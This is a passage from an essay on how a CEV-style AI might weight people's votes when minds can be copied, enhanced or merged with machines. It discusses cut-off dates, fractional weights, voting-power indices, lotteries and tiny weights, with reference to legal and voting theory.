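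Weights based on mental capacity create the opposite pressure, because each group needs to enhance its members about as fast as its rivals do to keep its share of the votes, whether or not they want it. Weights based on years left to live would reward whoever could buy the longest life. Equal votes and conservation avoid these particular incentives, because a person who gains or loses abilities still has the same vote.

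### Limits on copying

If votes are equal, the most direct remedy for copying is to forbid it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. They add that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. A digital mind could inspect these computers, report any crimes, and then delete its memory of everything else it saw.

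Participants in *Ideas wanted* disagreed about whether a ban on copying would be worth it. One expected unrestricted copying to fill the solar system with copies of some man from Alaska who really likes himself. Another said that a world without copying would be hell, and a third that there is a limit to how happy you can make seven billion people. A fourth predicted that giving every legal copy a vote would make governments restrict copying severely. The result, they thought, would be either a huge class of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the government brutally repressed.

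Under conservation, an extra copy brings no extra votes, so most limits on copying are unnecessary for voting. A government might still want limits for other reasons, such as the cost of supporting the copies.

### A date before anyone could cheat

Another remedy is a cut-off date. The commenter on Wei Dai's story who wanted to keep people born through IVF out of the first round also suggested excluding anyone born after about 2005. The voters could admit those excluded later, but if the designers wrongly let in ten trillion manufactured voters, it would be too late to remove them because they would outvote everybody else.

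A commenter's suggestion that the AI punish cheating ran into the same problem. The AI would commit in advance to destroying the copies of anyone who copied himself a trillion times. Wei Dai asked whose wishes would lead it to do that when Dr. Evil already had 99% of the weight. The commenter conceded that such an AI would stop later imitators but not Dr. Evil himself. A rule against copying therefore has to be in place before the first count.

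A future date would make matters worse, because everyone would know how long they had to copy themselves or postpone an operation. A date in the past gives nobody time to react. It would also protect the stroke patient, as long as the designers recorded his voting weight before the stroke and didn't change it afterwards.

Freezing weights on a set date would stop Dr. Evil from gaining by copying himself afterwards, but he could still gain by brainwashing his neighbours, because their wishes could still change. To remove that incentive, the AI could extrapolate everyone from what they were like on that date, using whatever records existed. This would lose less than it seems to, since extrapolation is supposed to work out what people would have learned. It would also reduce the reward for murder, because the AI could still count a victim who had been alive on that date.

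One commenter compared the killer to an heir who murders another heir. If he does it after their rich relative has died, he usually forfeits his own inheritance. The commenter thought he would still collect if he did it before the relative died and the will made no exception for murder.

The same comparison suggests two ways to give votes to children born later. They could get part of their parents' share, as in an ordinary inheritance, or the same share as every other descendant, as a family trust can provide. Equal shares favour large families and might tempt people to manufacture descendants. If children inherit only their parents' votes, power becomes concentrated in small families.

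Suppose children split their parents' votes equally. If every couple in one family has a single child, four grandparents with one vote each have one grandchild with four votes. If every couple in another family has four children, each child gets half a vote, and if those children marry people who also have half a vote, each grandchild gets a quarter. The grandchild in the small family then has 16 times the vote of a grandchild in the large one. Inherited weights work for copies because nobody has to make copies, but among children they would bring back hereditary privilege, since people's votes would depend on the family they were born into.

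### Asking what is fair, and keeping quiet

One commenter proposed that the AI first extrapolate a small group of moral philosophers and let them decide how to count everyone else. Another asked who would choose the philosophers, and suggested an even smaller group. A third thought the AI could ask everyone what was fair, because Dr. Evil's copies would honestly answer that they didn't care. A sceptic then imagined one of hundreds of billions of copies sincerely answering that it would be perfectly fair for Dr. Evil to rule the universe.

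The last proposal was secrecy. If nobody knew that the AI was about to run, nobody would copy themselves, refuse an implant or open a free clinic to influence it. The commenter who suggested this admitted that, as a member of the public, he would distrust any organisation that did it and suspect that some nonsense about a hypothetical Dr. Evil was a cover for something sinister.

Keeping the vote-weighting rule secret would stop people from exploiting it, but would also prevent anyone from checking whether the designers have given themselves extra votes. The designers need secrecy only while people could still exploit the rule. If they publish it after the cut-off date, people can inspect it without being able to multiply their votes.

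## Whether fractional weights remove sudden jumps in the result

Grading people's votes is meant to avoid sharp lines, but the AI's decision can often still change suddenly even when each person's vote falls gradually. When the schoolteacher's doctors replace another 1% of her neurons, she seems at most slightly less human than she was the month before. Her vote should therefore fall only slightly, and the AI's decision should hardly change, but that small drop could be enough to change the decision abruptly.

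Lawyers have a similar debate. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, calls a legal rule "smooth" if a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the result, and "bumpy" if a small change sometimes has a large effect and sometimes has none. Many jurisdictions used to give nothing to accident victims who were even slightly to blame for their own injuries. Most now reduce the compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, so someone who is 10% to blame for $100,000 of harm might recover $90,000. Under a smooth rule, a small error in measuring fault produces only a small error in the award.

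*Continuity in Morality and Law* (Segev 2021) examines the argument that morality is usually continuous and that the law should usually follow it. One objection is that what we ought to do may not come in degrees, even if everything that matters morally does. On a common view, the action with the best consequences is obligatory and an action with very slightly worse consequences is wrong. Segev prefers to say that the second action is only slightly worse. That may be the right way to judge an AI's choice, but the AI still has to pick one action.

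Writing about tax, Shaviro (2010) gives two possible reasons for sharp lines. Gradual measurement may be too costly or impossible, or the result may have to be all-or-nothing, as in an election that only one candidate can win. A tax bill can be any number of dollars, so tax law can often have gradual results, and *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) argues that sliding scales are frequently practical there. The dispute between A and B is more like the election.

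### Gradual totals and sudden winners

In the population of 210, let each enhanced person have a whole vote and each hybrid a weight of h. A's total is always 100, while B's is 60 + 50h.

| Hybrid's weight | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 | 80 | A |
| 0.79 | 100 | 99.5 | A |
| 0.81 | 100 | 100.5 | B |
| 1.00 | 100 | 110 | B |

B's total rises steadily with the hybrids' weight, but the outcome doesn't change until that weight passes 0.8. Then B's 110 supporters go from getting nothing to getting everything they want, and A's 100 supporters go from getting everything they want to getting nothing. If A and B are the only options and the AI has to pick one for certain, no set of weights can prevent this jump, because A wins at some weights and B wins at others, so the result must switch somewhere in between.

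By the scheme's own measure, the switch does little harm. If the right weight is 0.81 and the designers use 0.79, the AI picks an outcome that falls half a vote short of the best one. Kolber's point about small errors therefore holds for the vote total, but B's supporters still lose the outcome they wanted because of an error of 0.02.

The switch looks more gradual to designers who don't yet know how strongly people care. Suppose the designers think B's supporters care between 0.5 and 1.5 times as strongly as A's, with every value equally likely. Raising the hybrids' weight from 0.79 to 0.81 then raises B's chance of winning from about 49.5% to 50.5%. Once the AI has worked out how strongly people care, it still gives everything to one side.

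A compromise can break the switch into smaller ones. Outcome C, from the earlier parliament example, gives each unmodified human 75% of what they want and everyone else 30%. With C available, A wins until the hybrids' weight reaches about 0.47, C wins from there to about 0.94, and B wins above that. The unmodified humans lose a quarter of what they want at the first switch and the rest at the second. A long series of compromises could make the changes almost gradual, but each would have to offer a good enough trade-off between the two groups. If C gave everyone else only 25%, for example, it would never win outright.

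### Voting power

Voting power can also change suddenly when weights change gradually. The *Banzhaf index* measures a voter's power by how often their vote would decide the result, across every way the other voters could vote.

The usual example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958, its six members had 17 votes between them, and a proposal needed 12 to pass.

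| Country | Votes | Share of votes | How often its vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 4 each | 24% each | 31% each |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 each | 12% each | 19% each |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 6% | 0% |

Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other supporters of a proposal had exactly 11 votes, which could never happen because every other country had an even number of votes. If a proposal had needed 11 votes instead of 12, Luxembourg would have had as much power as Belgium, which had twice as many votes.

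*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) corrects the textbook account. The rule applied only when the treaty required a proposal from the European Commission. In other weighted votes, a measure also needed the support of four countries. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them, so Luxembourg could be the fourth country they needed.

Luxembourg could also gain a great deal of power through an alliance. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settled their position by majority vote and then cast their five votes together, each would decide the result about 19% of the time, and Luxembourg's partners would lose nothing by this measure. A similar alliance would not help the hybrids under the graded weights, because they and the enhanced people together have only 68 votes against 100.

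A voter with a small weight can also have a lot of power. If three voters have weights of 49, 49 and 2, and a motion needs 51, any two of them can pass it, so all three have equal power. Reducing the smallest weight from 2 to 1.9 would leave that voter with no power. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008) gives a similar example with weights of 8, 7 and 2 and a quota of 9.

The same thing happens to the hybrids if each group votes together. They have no power while their weight is below 0.8, but with 0.81 each they have 40.5 votes between them and as much power as the 100 unmodified humans.

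These jumps are so large because there are only three groups. If all 210 people made up their minds independently, with an even chance of supporting either side, then under the graded weights an unmodified human would decide the result about 6.6% of the time and a hybrid about 2.6%, almost exactly in proportion to their weights of 1 and 0.4.

Research on voting power supports both views. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (2014) notes that power can be highly sensitive to the quota. But *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) reports an earlier finding that a small player's power, measured by the Shapley–Shubik index (the Shapley value applied to voting), tends to stay close to its weight over a wide range of quotas, starting at one half. Fractions would therefore work roughly as intended on questions that divide every group internally, but badly on questions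 such as whether to go on making implants, where most hybrids would vote the same way.

### Thresholds for acting and blocking

CEV would add points at which the result could switch, because it requires more agreement to steer the future than to block something. Yudkowsky gives no exact thresholds, so suppose a plan needs two thirds of the total weight to go ahead, and strong objections from 10% of the weight can block it. Enhanced people still have whole votes.

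| Hybrid's weight | What changes at this point |
|---|---|
| 0.36 | The hybrids reach 10% and can block plans by themselves |
| 0.40 | Unmodified humans and hybrids together reach two thirds and can carry out plans that enhanced people only mildly dislike |
| 0.80 | B overtakes A, if the AI has to choose between them |

A designer who chose 0.4 as a cautious middle figure would put the hybrids exactly on one of these thresholds. CEV calls for more consensus on narrower plans, so each plan could have its own threshold. There would then be many more switches, but each would affect only one plan. Most would be between acting and leaving things alone, where a mistake is usually easier to correct later than a mistaken choice between A and B.

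Yudkowsky wants one abrupt change as a safety measure. If people's volitions are too muddled or unpredictable, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. A slight increase in muddle could then stop the AI, but he would much rather have it fail visibly than carry on with a bad guess.

### Rules that change gradually

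The AI can avoid most jumps by dividing something among the groups instead of choosing a winner. If it divided the land using the graded weights, for example, B's supporters would get about 40%. Raising each hybrid's weight from 0.40 to 0.41 would increase their side's share by less than 0.2 percentage points.

This division also maximizes the weighted sum if doubling a side's share benefits its members by the same amount however much they already have, because maximizing the sum is then equivalent to maximizing the product in Nash's rule. But if every extra acre were worth the same, giving all the land to A's supporters would maximize the sum, and the sudden switch would return.

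Many people find proportional division attractive anyway. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss donors who are unsure which moral theory is right and split their money among charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that support each one. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supported it.

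Dividing resources can be wasteful, because two groups may each need a hospital and have enough for only half of one. It may also fail to stop the groups from interfering with each other. If A's supporters want dark night skies and B's want cities that shine all night, giving each side its own land will not satisfy A's supporters, because the light from B's cities will still reach their sky.

If the AI holds a weighted lottery instead, B has about a 40% chance of winning. Only the probability changes gradually, since one side still gets everything after the draw. The winning outcome would have 87 votes on average, compared with 100 if the AI always picked A. B's supporters would win about 405 of 1,000 separate decisions like this, which might seem fair to everyone, but luck can't even out over a single permanent decision.

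Newberry and Ord worry that a lottery could select an option that almost everyone shuns. Their parliament avoids this because the option with the most votes wins, but that brings back the sudden switch. A compromise between the two methods would be a lottery that favours the leading option more heavily. If a and b are the totals for A and B, the chance of B could be

bᵏ / (aᵏ + bᵏ)

where a larger k gives the leader a bigger advantage.

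| Total for B, if A has 100 | Chance of B, k = 1 | Chance of B, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 40% | 2% |
| 95 | 49% | 37% |
| 105 | 51% | 62% |

With k = 10, the chances still change gradually near a tie, but an option with one supporter among 210 people would practically never win. However, somebody has to choose k, and with the graded weights a designer who wanted A could use that choice to cut B's chance from 40% to 2%.

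### Very small weights

Designers who use a graded scale also have to decide whether it ever reaches zero. The resemblance formula, exp(−d²/s²), never does, so beings with tiny votes could affect the result if there were enough of them. A being whose distance from the prototype is 3.7 times s gets about a millionth of a vote. A trillion such beings would have about a million votes between them, which eight billion people could easily outvote, but 8 quadrillion would have about as many votes as the eight billion people.

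When a vote is close, much smaller weights can decide it. With the graded weights, A beats B by 32 votes. A trillion minds that wanted B could reverse that result if each had slightly more than 32 trillionths of a vote. Conservation of weight would prevent this if the minds were all copies of one person, but not if they were separate minds.

The designers could set every weight below a thousandth to zero. A being just below that line would lose almost nothing, but a trillion of them would lose nearly a billion votes. Or the designers could cap the combined votes of all beings with weights below 0.01 at 5% of the total. The influence of these beings would grow gradually with their numbers until it reached the cap. But this scheme also has a sharp line, because a trillion beings with weights of 0.0101 would be exempt from the cap and have about ten billion votes.

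A parliament might round very small weights to zero without anyone intending it. Newberry and Ord note that it is unclear what a fraction of a delegate would look like, and suggest avoiding "partial people" by enlarging the parliament until everybody's share is a whole number of delegates. To represent one being with a millionth of a vote, the parliament would need a million delegates for each unmodified human.

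Perhaps some tiny claims shouldn't add up. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, consider the stages between an unfertilised human egg and a newborn baby. Two newborns are more valuable than one, but two unfertilised eggs are no more valuable than one. Someone could similarly say that a trillion thermostats have no more claim to a vote than one thermostat, which has none. This is a good reason to give thermostats a weight of exactly zero. The designers would still have to decide where, between thermostats and people, wishes begin to add up.

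### A line, a scale or a few steps

A rule with a few levels of weight is a possible compromise between a sharp line and a graded scale. To compare all three, suppose the 50 hybrids do 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 99% of their thinking in a machine. A sharp line gives a whole vote to those with a machine share of up to 50% and nothing to the rest. A three-level rule gives a whole vote up to 25%, half a vote up to 75% and nothing above that. A graded scale gives each hybrid a weight equal to their biological share. The table shows the effect of a faulty scanner that overstates everybody's machine share by two percentage points.

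| Rule | Jumps in weight | Hybrids who lose weight | Most that anyone loses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp line | 1 | 1 | 1 vote | 1 vote |
| Three levels | 2 | 2 | 0.5 votes | 1 vote |
| Graded scale | None | 50 | 0.02 votes | About 1 vote |

The hybrids lose about one vote in total under every rule, so grading does not protect the result from a scanner that always errs in the same direction. It does keep the hybrid at 49% from losing a whole vote, as they would under the sharp line. Grading helps more if the scanner is equally likely to be two points too high or too low for each person. The typical error in the hybrids' total is then about 0.14 votes with the graded scale, 0.5 with three levels and 0.7 with the sharp line.

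The rules would also lead to different disputes. Under the sharp line, only the few hybrids near 50% have reason to argue about their scans, but they have a whole vote at stake. Everyone could gain a little by challenging their scan under the graded scale, and more by challenging the formula, which has many more details to dispute than a single cut-off.

Levels can create odd incentives too. *Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, a forum post, gives the example of US federal mandatory minimum sentences for cocaine trafficking, which are five years from 500 grams and ten years from 5 kilograms. A trafficker with 500 grams can add another kilogram without facing a higher minimum. Similarly, under the three-level rule, a hybrid could increase their machine share from 27% to 75% without losing any more of their vote. The post notes that 100 brackets would make the jumps smaller but the regulations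 long and opaque, and recommends a formula instead.

Kolber accepts that a simple line is sometimes better. Police officers deciding whether they need a warrant for an arrest can easily apply the distinction between felonies and lesser crimes, even if it isn't a very good measure of how serious a crime is. An AI that can model people's brains doesn't need such a simple rule, but the people who have to agree on the rule and check it might.

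Katz and Sandroni's deeper objection to graded scales is that we often cannot rank the cases in the middle. They borrow an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. A thousand people scattered around Hyde Park may be a borderline crowd, and so may six angry people shouting outside a government building. A seventh person would make the angry group more of a crowd than before, but not necessarily more of a crowd than the thousand in the park.

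Suppose the stroke patient seems about as human as a woman whose gene edits changed some of her drives. If his implant did 49% of his thinking instead of 50%, he might be slightly more human, but it would be strange to conclude that he was now more human than she was. A numerical scale that had given them the same score would require that conclusion. Putting both on the same level would avoid it, though the designers would still have to rank people close to the edge of a level.

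The same paper describes a committee with 100 job candidates. The members agree on hiring three and rejecting 90, but disagree about the other seven. If the number of vacancies is flexible, they will be tempted to hire either three or ten, because they have no convincing way to rank the seven. Designers who followed this example would admit either the beings everyone accepted as human or those at least one person accepted. The stroke patient would get a whole vote under the second rule, since his wife would accept him as human.

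People do split the difference when they settle out of court. Katz and Sandroni discuss an 1818 case, with simplified figures, in which a buyer paid $5,000 in advance for cotton the seller never delivered. The buyer wanted all of it back. The seller offered $2,000, because the price of cotton had fallen and the buyer would have lost $3,000 if the sale had gone ahead. They might well have settled for $3,500, but the court had to decide who was right, and the buyer won.

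Unmodified humans and hybrids could settle on a weight of 0.4 in the same way, without agreeing on a reason for it. Katz and Sandroni think such settlements depend on what the parties expect a judge to decide. The hybrids would have no court to appeal to, so the weight would probably depend on each side's bargaining power.
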